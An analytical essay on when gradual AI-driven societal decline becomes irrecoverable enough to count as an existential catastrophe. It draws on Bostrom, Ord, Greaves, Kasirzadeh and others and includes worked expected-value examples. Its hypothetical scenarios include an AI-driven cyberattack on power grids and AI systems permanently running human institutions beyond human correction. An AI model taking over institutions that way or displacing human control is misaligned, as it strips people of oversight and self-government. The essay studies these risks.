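# When gradual societal damage from AI becomes irrecoverable and counts as an existential catastrophe

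## The question and the slow pathways it concerns

An existential catastrophe destroys all or most of the value that humanity's future could have had. Extinction is one example, but people could also survive such a catastrophe, for instance under a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly pictured the catastrophe as sudden, caused by a superintelligent machine that escapes human control. More recently, some have argued that AI could cause one slowly, through many smaller losses of working institutions, skills, trust and human influence. A slow pathway is a course of events in which such harm builds up over years or decades.

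Societies often recover from decline. The question is what prevents recovery, and when slow damage from AI becomes irrecoverable. Suppose two societies suffer the same loss of income and freedom, and the same number of their courts and schools stop working. One rebuilds within three generations and the other never does. An observer who measured both at their lowest point might find no difference between them, yet only the second society's decline could count as an existential catastrophe.

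*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how much the badness of a catastrophe depends on whether survivors recover. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war. He saw it between the two wars, because killing everyone also prevents all the history that would have followed, perhaps a billion years of it. This argument holds only if the survivors of the 99% war eventually rebuild. If their descendants stay in the ruins until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, the difference between the two wars is much smaller.

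### Four properties of a harm

People often use "severe" to cover four properties of a harm that are better kept separate. Scope is how many people the harm reaches. Severity is how badly it affects them while it lasts, and duration is how long it lasts. Recoverability is whether a realistic route leads back to a stated level of functioning within a stated time. Recovery need not restore the old institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a recovered civilization could look quite unlike today's and still have the capacity for a viable human future.

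How far a harm spreads and whether it is permanent vary independently. A pandemic can reach the whole world and be over in a few years, while the death of the last speaker of an unrecorded language causes a local but permanent loss.

Duration and recoverability are the easiest pair to confuse, since a harm that has lasted for centuries looks permanent. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives an example that shows the difference. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, and its surveillance makes escape impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to place the catastrophe at the start of the regime. That seems right, because recovery became impossible once the regime was inescapable, when the harm had barely begun. Conversely, a society could be miserable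 for five hundred years and still be able to recover at any point.

Bostrom's own scheme does not separate the four. He grades risks by scope, severity and probability, and includes duration in scope and permanence in severity. Scope runs from personal through local and global to "pan-generational" (affecting nearly all future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. A risk is existential if its scope is pan-generational and its severity is at least crushing. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, says that writers on AI similarly distinguish existential from social risks partly by severity, by which they mean whether the effects are limited and recoverable or irreversible and catastrophic.

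Combining these properties in a single scale of severity does no harm for an asteroid that kills everyone, because they all reach their maximum at once. In a slow pathway, they may not change together. Conditions could stay merely endurable for decades while the means of improving them disappear, and a single scale would reflect the conditions but not the loss of those means.

### What the standard definitions require

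Bostrom calls a risk existential if it could cause the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves regards the two wordings as essentially equivalent. She explains that Ord leaves out extinction because it is superfluous (an extinct humanity has no potential left), and that he too means the loss to be permanent, although his official wording doesn't include the word "permanent". Ord says that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and he names three: a world without humans, a world without civilization, and a world whose civilization is intact but stuck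 in a terrible form.

Neither definition mentions speed, violence or the number of deaths, so a slow decline can qualify. But it must be permanent and it must destroy "potential", a term with several competing readings, from the value of the best future still possible to the average value of all possible futures.

Sienicki and Sienicki list three conditions that keep a civilization-scale disaster from being existential: humans survive, enough civilizational capacity remains or people can restore it, and meaningful human agency remains available or recoverable. They add that all this holds "under the adopted temporal criteria". The choice of time limit matters because a society might be unable to recover from a harm within ten years but able to do so within a thousand or a million.

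### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh's paper is the most direct attempt to connect ordinary AI harms with existential ones. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller AI-caused disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse. She contrasts this with a "decisive" hypothesis, in which the risk comes from abrupt, large-scale events caused by superintelligent AI.

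She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. Different kinds of AI system each disturb some part of society, such as the labour market, elections or network security. These disturbances spread through the connections between the economy, politics and the military, and amplify one another through feedback. In one of her examples, governments extend surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments respond with more. As the effects accumulate, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disturbance is more likely to worsen the existing ones than to prompt a repair. Past some critical threshold, a modest shock is enough to bring down the whole system. The decline need not be smooth, and her sketch of it zigzags to allow for local recoveries within an overall trend towards greater fragility.

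In a hypothetical scenario set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and synthetic media have made it hard to establish what is true. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts lead to market crashes, which lead to riots. Distrust created by earlier disinformation hampers every attempt to restore order. Governments are too occupied with crises at home to respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

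Kasirzadeh's scenario is a coherent account of how a collapse might start and spread, though it is a thought experiment, and she asks for simulations to test the hypothesis. It gives much less detail about what happens afterwards. It ends with recovery "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse a real possibility. Distrust, paralysed governments and war explain why the first years would go badly, but not why people could not rebuild a century or two later. Bostrom had already written that one might expect civilization to be rebuilt even after a global nuclear war, so a plausible story of permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not occur. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by pointing to the interconnection of the modern world, but this too bears mainly on how far a collapse would spread.

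The accumulative hypothesis includes unrecoverability in its definition, so it excludes any build-up of harms that ends in a recoverable collapse. It offers no independent test for telling which build-ups those are. Kasirzadeh acknowledges part of this. She says in a footnote that setting a critical threshold for AI's social risks would have to draw on risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and continual monitoring, but she leaves the evaluation of such thresholds to other work. Her conclusion lists the need for better methods of identifying when disruptions become critically significant among the open problems.

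Two thresholds matter here: the fragility beyond which a modest shock would make society collapse, and the damage beyond which society could not recover. Kasirzadeh proposes a monitoring system modelled on how financial regulators watch for systemic risk. Such a system could in principle find the fragility threshold without showing whether society could recover after crossing it. Financial systems have crossed their fragility thresholds many times, and people have rebuilt them. Whether a slow pathway is existential depends on the recovery threshold, but almost all the detail in the accumulative hypothesis concerns the fragility threshold.

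### Gradual disempowerment

The other slow pathway does not require a collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they depend on human work and thought, and that as AI replaces both, people could permanently lose their influence over these systems.

Here too, permanence needs its own argument. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a process in which people transfer consequential authority to AI, meaningful human agency erodes, and the realistic means of restoring it disappear. Only then is the disempowerment permanent. They insist that each step requires separate support. A society that has delegated a great deal to AI may still have the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Evidence of delegation, however plentiful, supports only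 the first step.

The literature does not yet use these terms consistently. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both pathways under one heading, "gradual or accumulative loss of control". It defines this by weakening resilience and a critical event, as Kasirzadeh would, but illustrates it with people whom AI has displaced from paid work. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), "accumulative AI risk" more narrowly means risk that develops through repeated interactions between users and AI systems. That paper presents such risk as deserving the same sustained attention as existential risk, so the harm it describes need not be existential. It is useful to distinguish a pathway that ends in collapse from one that may end in prosperity, because losing the ability to recover would look entirely different in the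 two.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines both pathways together and objects that the feedback in them exclusively reinforces the danger. He argues that people who see their position worsening can be expected to reinterpret what is happening, organise and fight, but the scenarios include no such resistance. "Exclusively" is slightly too strong for Kasirzadeh, who does mention a capacity for self-correction, though only to say that it diminishes. Still, the weakness is real. A model that contains no force capable of reversing a decline will show every decline as irreversible, so it cannot help distinguish irreversible declines from recoverable ones.

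### Three criteria and three cases

Three criteria for drawing the line recur in this literature:

- **Permanent loss of potential.** A decline is existential if it destroys most of what the future could have been worth, whatever form the destruction takes.
- **Collapse without recovery.** A decline is existential if the organisation, technology and production that sustain civilization fall apart and never return.
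- **Loss of the capacity for self-correction.** A decline is existential if society can no longer notice that it is on a bad course and change it.

The criteria often agree. An inescapable and stagnant tyranny over a ruined planet, for example, meets all of them. The cases below are constructed so that the criteria disagree. None is a forecast, and each outcome is stipulated, although people living through such events would not know the outcome in advance.

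**Case A.** AI-driven damage to institutions leaves every society on Earth poorer and less free for two centuries. Then they recover fully, and their long-term prospects are as good as if the decline had never happened.

**Case B.** People stay healthy and rich. AI systems run their institutions, and people can never again change what those institutions do.

**Case C.** Civilization collapses and later recovers its population, technology and production, but a good future is less likely than before the collapse.

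Of the cases that end well, Case A involves the most suffering over the longest time. About eight generations live and die during its two centuries of decline, and by any ordinary moral standard it is among the worst things that could happen. But two centuries is only one five-millionth of the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, a figure Bostrom takes from Parfit. A criterion based only on the long-run future would therefore give Case A almost no weight. If the decline lasted two hundred million years, however, a fifth of that future would be lost even if the recovery were complete, so the criterion cannot depend only on whether recovery eventually happens.

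In Case B society has not collapsed, and statistics on income or life expectancy would look like a success. The case follows what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people keep considerable wealth in absolute terms but their share of economic influence shrinks. They judge that this would be an enormous loss of human potential even if quality of life never fell below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends it chose. Someone who cares more about how lives go than about who decides could reasonably ask what has been lost if the institutions happen to keep treating people well. But nothing in the case guarantees that they will, and people would have no remedy if they stopped.

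In Case C, cities, factories and universities have been rebuilt, so the collapse was recoverable in the usual sense. But the rebuilt states may trust one another less, or their politics may have hardened, and the odds of a good long-run future may have dropped. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability. By that definition, Case C could be an existential catastrophe despite the recovery if the odds have dropped far enough.

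## Permanent loss of potential

Whether a decline counts as irrecoverable depends on what Bostrom and Ord mean by humanity's "potential". Greaves reviews the options, looking for a definition that covers both extinction and disasters that humanity survives but that are about as bad. She therefore measures disasters against premature extinction. She specifies "premature" because humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down. Some moral theories give grounds to doubt that early extinction would be enormously bad, and she accepts that their adherents would need a different benchmark.

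### The best future still possible

The simplest proposal equates potential with the value of the best future that can still happen. Potential can then fall but presumably never rise, because a future that was impossible yesterday can't become possible today. In Greaves's example, someone who skips a party may permanently lose the lifelong relationship that would have begun there. An existential catastrophe would be an event that drastically reduces potential, and it would be irreversible by definition.

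Almost nothing would count as irrecoverable if the criterion were a permanent loss of potential. One reason is that a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put everything back atom by atom, even after extinction, so strictly speaking no good future ever becomes impossible. The criterion could be limited to realistic possibilities, but a possibility is realistic when it is likely enough, so the criterion would then be about likelihood instead of possibility.

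The other problem arises even without exotic physics. In the case that Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. People still have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it, after which they could build whatever they would have built otherwise. The best possible future is therefore about as good as before, so potential has hardly fallen and the takeover doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves rejects that verdict, which is hard to accept because a 1% chance of escape leaves nearly all of the disaster in place.

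Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already used the example of a similar regime to challenge Bostrom's definition. If entering the regime is not an existential catastrophe, the term excludes exactly the kind of event that people concerned with existential risk try to prevent. If it is one, people would have to withdraw the label if humanity escaped, because the loss would not have been permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace this problem to the fact that potential comes in degrees, so the takeover can remove most of it and leave a little.

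Strict readings still appear in AI policy. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades the ways people might lose control of AI and reserves its highest grade for harm from which no future action would let society recover. Extinction meets that standard, but few forms of gradual damage would meet it while people were still alive, because someone could nearly always describe an action that might work, such as a general strike or a mutiny among a regime's guards.

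A more generous variant, which Ord considers in a note, measures potential by how well the future would be expected to go if humanity took the best possible course from now on. Greaves thinks this excludes the cases that cause concern, because many of them are catastrophes precisely because people will not take the best course. In a slow pathway, for example, people might be able to regain control of their institutions if everyone on Earth stopped using AI on the same day. By this standard they would have kept most of their potential, even though it would be absurd to expect them to do this.

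### The value actually lost

Another approach, which Greaves calls an ex post definition, counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. By "the value of the future" she means the difference between how things go and how they would have gone if humanity had died out immediately and painlessly. This can include benefits to animals but excludes the pleasures of aliens whom humanity never meets.

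Under this definition, the takeover in the escape-hatch case is an existential catastrophe if the regime lasts, but not if people overthrow it. The day after the takeover, people could say at most that it is 99% likely to be one. Nobody can be sure beforehand, or even long afterwards, while the regime might still fall. The definition is still usable, because people can try to prevent events that would probably turn out to be existential catastrophes, just as they try to prevent fires without knowing which would have spread.

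The definition has some odd implications. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes whom the stranger meets and when, which eventually changes which people are born. If one of those people founds a permanent world tyranny a century later, the help counts as an existential catastrophe. One could rule this out by counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami were part of the tsunami. But most of the loss from extinction or permanent tyranny lies in the long future that follows, so this rule would also exclude these standard examples. It would work even less well for slow pathways, whose early stages may do little harm at the time.

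It works better to count only consequences that people could reasonably have predicted. But Greaves argues that it is simpler to put probabilities directly into the definition, because a predictable consequence is one that was likely given what people knew.

### Expected value and the loss threshold

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had done this in a single phrase, "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Greaves makes the phrase precise. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

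E(V, p) − E(V, p_C) > α × (E(V, p) − E(V, p_X))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the value of a possible future.
- p is a set of probabilities for the possible futures, as judged by a particular person at a particular time.
- E(V, p) is the expected value of the future, calculated with the probabilities p.
- p_C is what p becomes on the supposition that C happens.
- X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and p_X is what p becomes on the supposition of X.
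- α is the loss threshold. Greaves suggests 90% but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

The left side is how much C lowers the expected value of the future, and the bracket on the right is how much extinction would lower it. So C is an existential catastrophe if it lowers that value by more than a fraction α of the amount extinction would.

Suppose the future is worth 100 before a takeover, and extinction is worth zero. After the takeover, the future is worth 5 if the regime lasts and 100 if people overthrow it, which happens with probability q. Its expected value is then 100q + 5(1 − q), or 5 + 95q, so the takeover has destroyed 95(1 − q). At α = 90% this loss must be more than 90, so q must be below about 5%. At α = 50% it must be more than 50, so q must be below about 47%.

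| Chance of escape | Expected value after takeover | Loss | Existential at α = 90%? | Existential at α = 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 95 | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 5.95 | 94.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 14.5 | 85.5 | No | Yes |
| 40% | 43 | 57 | No | Yes |
| 50% | 52.5 | 47.5 | No | No |

The dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling easily counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold, but a regime with a 10% or 40% chance counts at only one of them. Irrecoverability is now a matter of degree, and α sets the cutoff. Greaves admits that α is somewhat arbitrary, and thinks it should be, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a slow decline and still disagree about whether it is existential.

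Neither threshold fits the everyday idea of an irrecoverable loss very well. At 50%, a regime could be an existential catastrophe with almost an even chance of recovery. At 90%, a regime could be inescapable and still not qualify. Suppose that it is slightly milder, so that the future is worth 15 if it lasts. Then the loss can never exceed 85, even if escape is impossible. In general, if the future is worth v under a lasting regime, the takeover destroys (100 − v)(1 − q). Severity and permanence trade off against each other, and a high chance of recovery can offset a terrible regime. (All of this assumes that recovery restores the full 100. In a world like Case C, where it doesn't, the loss is larger.)

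Sienicki and Sienicki multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that it leads to an existential outcome. They label the second factor I, for irreversibility, but warn that it is a probability and not a physical measure. For the dictatorship with the escape hatch, where the probability of recovery, q, is 1%, I would be 99%. Their method lets an analyst report how likely recovery is without first deciding how unlikely it must be for the catastrophe to count as existential. They also require anyone who claims an irreversible loss to explain why the realistic routes to restoration would stay closed. In the dictatorship example, that explanation would justify setting q at 1% when someone else proposes 40%.

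### Losing the last hope, and escaping after all

Expected value can fall more than once. If people enter the regime and later lose their chance of escape, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count two existential catastrophes, because the takeover destroyed most of the expected value and the loss of that chance destroyed most of what remained. However, the second event is a catastrophe in their sense only if the chance of escape accounted for most of the remaining value. With the numbers above, losing a 1% chance of escape would not count, because most of the remaining value lay in life under the regime and expected value falls only from 5.95 to 5, or about 16%.

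If the chance of escape is 30%, the takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 33.5, a loss of about 67%, and the end of hope lowers it from 33.5 to 5, a loss of about 85%. At α = 90%, neither event is an existential catastrophe, though together they destroy 95% of the original value. A decline with no single decisive event could likewise destroy most of the value without any one step counting as an existential catastrophe.

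Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the reverse, an event that greatly raises expected value, an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. If people overthrow the regime against the odds, humanity has gone through an existential catastrophe and then an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves likes this description because it explains why the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to avoid, given the evidence at the time, while allowing that it turned out far less bad than anyone expected. But the description requires giving up the assumption that nobody ever recovers from an existential catastrophe.

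### Lasting losses below the threshold

The choice of α would matter little if possible futures fell into two groups, one very good and one nearly worthless. Any event that moved the world from the first group to the second would exceed every plausible threshold. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide roughly this way.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that possible futures probably don't divide into two kinds, one nearly ideal and the other with little value. Groups with different values might share the resources of space, so the future could contain any fraction of the best possible value, depending on who controlled how much. Even a permanent dictatorship could lead to a future of almost any value, depending on what the dictator wanted. The paper finds the arguments for a two-way division weak. One is that any reasonably good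 civilization will gradually become nearly ideal, but people might never work out what is best, or might not care about it if they did.

Its main example is a strong world government. In this example, there is a 1% chance that terrorists will use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone within the century. A world government would remove that risk but permanently reduce the value of civilization by 5%, through more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity. If a surviving civilization without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Someone who cared only about preventing existential catastrophes would still choose the government, because a 5% loss is far below any α that anyone has proposed.

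A slow decline could easily end the same way, leaving courts, schools and public debate permanently a little worse. That loss would be irreversible but too small to count as an existential catastrophe. It could still matter enormously, because on these numbers a permanent loss of 5% of humanity's potential is as bad as a 5% chance of immediate extinction.

### Secret lock-in

The formula does not specify exactly how to adjust probabilities when we suppose that an event happens. Greaves shows why this matters with a case called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Everyone else may find out later.

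Conditioning, the most familiar way of adjusting probabilities, counts the discovery that the regime is permanent as an existential catastrophe, although intuitively the catastrophe was the takeover and the discovery is only terrible news about it. To condition on an event, one discards every possible future in which it doesn't happen and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that the regime is permanent, in which case the future is worth 5, and that otherwise they will win and the future is worth 100. The expected value of the future is then 81. In nearly all the futures where they find strong evidence of permanence, the regime really is permanent, so conditioning on their finding it lowers the expected value to about 5. That is a loss of about 94%, which is enough to count as an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

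Greaves prefers an adjustment called counterfactual imaging. It takes each way the world might be and asks what would happen there if the event occurred. If the regime isn't permanent, finding evidence that it is would not make it so, and people would merely have been misled. The probability of permanence therefore stays at 20%, the expected value stays at 81, and the discovery destroys nothing. (The same distinction separates two well-known answers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to choose an act for what it causes or for what it indicates.)

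She doesn't think conditioning would lead anyone to waste resources here, because people could hardly make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. For a slow pathway, though, the difference affects when we say the catastrophe happened. A society may pass the point of no return decades before anyone can show that it has. If the definition dated the catastrophe to the moment of proof, people would focus on the wrong decades.

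### Evidence or objective chances

Greaves's preferred version uses evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly a person's evidence supports each possible future, regardless of what that person believes. Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can therefore differ between people with different evidence and change as new evidence comes in.

Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can also depend on how it is described. Suppose the evidence before the takeover suggests that any world dictatorship would have a 20% chance of being permanent. Described as "a dictatorship takes over the world", the event lowers expected value from 100 to 81, which is well short of existential. Described as "a permanent dictatorship takes over the world", the same event lowers it to 5. Greaves uses the second kind of description when she says that a permanent takeover should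 count even if people never stop expecting to recover. That seems right for judging a case whose facts are given, but people in the middle of a slow decline would be justified in using only the first kind.

Catastrophes that everyone already knows about pose a further puzzle. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and people assess it in 2023, their probabilities already account for it, so supposing that it happened changes nothing and the calculated loss is zero. The obvious answer is to use the evidence available just before 2010. Greaves notes that philosophers of science face a similar problem in explaining how long-known evidence can support a new theory, and expects a solution to one problem to work for the other.

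The alternative is to use objective chances. On this view, the chance that people will overthrow a regime is a fact about the regime and its world, whether or not anyone knows it. An existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if expected value, calculated from these chances, falls by more than the fraction α. This correctly places the catastrophe of a secret lock-in at the takeover, when the chance of escape collapsed, and not at the discovery, when the chance did not change. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also have objective probabilities in mind.

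These chances are hard to specify. If the fundamental laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future had a chance of 100% all along, and no event could change that chance. Greaves therefore turns to higher-level theories. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads even in a deterministic universe, and President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But higher-level theories range from biology to psychology and social science, and it isn't clear which should determine the chances. Mainly for this reason, she leans towards using evidential probabilities instead, though she regards using chances as reasonable too.

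Objective chances seem to better fit the idea that a society may not notice when it loses the ability to recover. They also make it possible to compare two dates when no single event stands out. But anyone who wants to know the objective chance of recovery has to estimate it from evidence, so the two versions will usually differ only in hindsight.

### Whether the loss must also be permanent

The formula does not require a loss to last. Greaves illustrates this with a deliberately unrealistic case, "Short-lived astronomical suffering". In the twenty-first century, a powerful sadist creates more people than are expected to live after 2200, and all of them endure unrelieved torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 the world returns to normal. If there are enough victims, expected value falls by as much as it would if humanity died out. Under the formula, this is an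 existential catastrophe, even though humanity's prospects in 2201 are unchanged.

She suggests that one might exclude such cases to concentrate on realistic ones, which all lower expected welfare across the whole of humanity's future. Her final definition therefore requires "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". A loss is permanent in her sense if, at every later date, the future from then on is worth much less than it would have been. The sadist's damage is permanent only in the sense that it will always be true that the sadist ruined the future as it looked from the 2020s.

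The escape hatch problem, in which a small chance of recovery kept a loss from being permanent, need not return if permanence is also defined in terms of expected welfare. A regime with a 1% chance of falling lowers expected welfare at every later date, as judged from the day of the takeover.

Very long declines are a harder problem. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objects that "permanent" is too strong because it leaves out a civilization that stays crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovers. Suppose humanity has a billion years left, with value spread evenly over them, and a decline makes the first 950 million worthless before a foreseeable recovery. Expected value falls by 95%, so the decline meets the formula at either threshold. But it fails the permanence condition, which Greaves added to exclude a fanciful burst of torture, because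 the future after the recovery is as good as it would have been without the decline. Requiring instead that the loss be spread over most of humanity's remaining future would still exclude the burst of torture while counting the 950-million-year decline.

### Who decides what the future is worth

Each of these definitions depends on a judgment about what makes a future valuable. Torres argues that no "facts of the matter" can settle what humanity's potential is. A transhumanist, who hopes people will use technology to transcend their biology, may think humanity's potential lies in ever greater intelligence, productivity and growth. An anarcho-primitivist may think life will reach its full potential only when people return to hunting and gathering. If so, the transhumanist would consider the collapse of industrial civilization an existential catastrophe, while the anarcho-primitivist would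 consider it progress.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that the field's leading definitions grew out of an outlook that most people do not share, one that combines transhumanism, the utilitarian aim of maximising total well-being, and a very strong concern for the distant future. Bostrom's classification treats failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. It would therefore put a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress in the same category as early extinction by nuclear war.

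Cremer and Kemp also consider Ord's proposal circular. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risks and then reflect at leisure on what its potential is, but people must already have some idea of that potential to know which risks to remove. Cremer and Kemp consider the reply that almost nobody wants certain futures, such as a nuclear winter. They accept it for extinction and a few similar outcomes, but expect much more disagreement about other futures.

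Greaves doubts that a purely descriptive definition would be better than an evaluative one. People discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, so it is no surprise that the definition involves value. The only purely descriptive candidate she finds is premature extinction, which leaves out permanent tyranny. A descriptive definition also wouldn't remove disagreement between people with different values. They would argue over how bad existential catastrophes are instead of which events qualify, and she sees no clear advantage in that. Someone who replaces "loss of value" with a list of concrete outcomes has also used their own values to draw up the list. Torres's own tentative replacement doesn't avoid this either, since it defines existential risk partly by harm to "any future population that we care about".

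The objection shows that a claim that some decline is existential is incomplete until the speaker says what they value, but not that the whole question is one of values. Cremer and Kemp propose to study the probability of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of different kinds of society. Greaves similarly suggests using values to choose which events to worry about, then studying those events in more neutral terms. In the worked example, how much a future under the regime is worth and where to set α are matters of value, but the chance that people will overthrow the regime is an empirical question on which a transhumanist and a primitivist could agree.

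### Verdicts on Cases A and B

If we judge by the actual outcome, Case A is not an existential catastrophe, because humanity fully recovers after two centuries of decline. Even if those two centuries were worth nothing, humanity would lose half the value of its future only if it had 400 years left and each year would otherwise have been equally valuable.

The answer is less certain under the expected-value definition, because Case A stipulates that people recover, not that they were likely to. Suppose the chance of recovery at the worst point was 3%, and the future without recovery was worth 5 out of 100. Then the decline was an existential catastrophe at either threshold, and the recovery was a eucatastrophe. If recovery was likely throughout, there was never an existential catastrophe. The definition could therefore classify two societies with the same history differently, depending on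 how likely each was to recover.

Some critics object to any scheme that could rank two centuries of misery below an existential catastrophe. *Endgame Philosophy* criticizes Bostrom's typology for placing mass suffering that people survive, and even genocide, in a lesser category than existential risk. Such categories need not rank harms by moral importance, though people can easily use them that way. Cremer and Kemp argue that the earliest work in the field did so, giving comparatively little moral weight to disasters that left humanity's long-run prospects intact.

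In Case B, people live well but have permanently lost control of their institutions. If potential means the best future still possible, they may have lost none of it, since the institutions might happen to produce a wonderful future on their own. That is another reason to reject this reading. If potential means expected value, the verdict depends entirely on how much the future is worth without human control, since by stipulation people have no chance of regaining it. At α = 90%, that future must be worth less than 10 out of 100 for the loss of control to count as existential, and at α = 50%, less than 50.

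Someone who cares only about health and comfort might put the figure at 80 if the institutions keep treating people well. Someone who values self-government for its own sake, or who thinks a free humanity would eventually have achieved far more than comfort, would put it lower. All of them must also consider that the good treatment might end. If there is an even chance of a future worth 80 and an even chance that the institutions turn against people and leave a future worth nothing, the expected value is 40. Case B is then an existential catastrophe at α = 50% but not at α = 90%.

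## Losses that accumulate without a single decisive event

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe without mentioning speed, but Ord adds a condition that seems to exclude slow pathways. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is merely bad in sum. He says an existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment of human history, "the point where we failed". On this view, a society that lost nearly all its prospects in thousands of small steps over three centuries would never have suffered an existential catastrophe, even if a dictatorship could have brought it to the same state in a day.

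### What "decisive" requires

Kasirzadeh cites Ord's remark as an example of the conventional view that existential catastrophes are sudden and cataclysmic. But Ord's comments on climate change show that a decisive event need not be sudden. He describes climate change as a gradual, continuous process with a delayed onset, to which everyone in the world contributes a little, yet he still thinks it could be an existential catastrophe. His main worry is that what people do now could "all but lock in" a later disaster, in which case he says the present could be the time of the catastrophe.

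A decisive event can also happen without looking like a disaster. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, written by Michael Aird for Convergence Analysis, illustrates this with several of Ord's examples. If humanity could achieve far more than it has so far, then permanently freezing civilisation in its present state, for example by irrevocably giving up technological progress, would be an existential catastrophe. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at the time but may already have lost most of what its life could have been. He also mentions worlds that never recognise some serious injustice, and worlds where people deliberately replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines can't feel anything.

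Most of these examples still contain a moment that matters more than the others, such as the decision to give up technology. Ord's condition therefore excludes fewer slow pathways than it first seems to. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis may satisfy it, because the build-up of harms she describes ends with a triggering event. The condition conflicts most clearly with gradual disempowerment, in which people might hand over one task after another to AI without ever deciding to hand over their civilization.

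Suppose a pandemic lowers the expected value of the future by 30%, and forty years later an unrelated dictatorship removes 30% of what remains. Together they destroy 51% of the original value, but it would be odd to call the pair an existential catastrophe. The losses in a slow pathway are more closely connected, since they have a common cause and each makes the next more likely. People routinely treat connected events as one, as they do with the battles of a long war.

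Greaves also distinguishes events from other things that might be true of the future. She suggests that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, while never founding one would not. But she includes the Industrial Revolution and the origin of multicellular life among plausible past examples of existential eucatastrophes, and neither happened quickly. If a gradual improvement can be a single event, a gradual decline presumably can be too.

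### Comparing two dates

Greaves's definition in terms of objective chances, which compares expected value at two dates, makes it unnecessary to decide what counts as one event.

Suppose that slow damage to institutions removes 5% of the remaining expected value every decade, so that a fraction 0.95ⁿ of the original value is left after n decades. About 51% is left after 13 decades and 49% after 14, so the loss passes the 50% threshold after roughly 140 years. It passes the 90% threshold after roughly 450 years, when just under 10% is left. The whole period counts as an existential catastrophe even though the loss in any single decade is far below either threshold.

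This comparison works only with objective chances. If it used people's own expectations at the two dates, bad news would count as damage. Greaves points out that a bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make someone much more pessimistic about humanity without being an existential catastrophe. The comparison would also miss extinction, because nobody would be left whose expectations could fall.

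Comparing expected value at two dates shows how much it has fallen but not why. The comparison would therefore count the unrelated pandemic and dictatorship, which Ord had good reason to leave out. It could also miss serious damage from AI. Suppose better medicine and better protection against asteroids would have raised expected value by 5% a decade, while AI lowered it by 5%. After 140 years, expected value would be about the same as at the start, so the comparison would show no catastrophe. Yet without the damage from AI, expected value would have been about twice as high. To say that AI has caused an existential catastrophe, one needs to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

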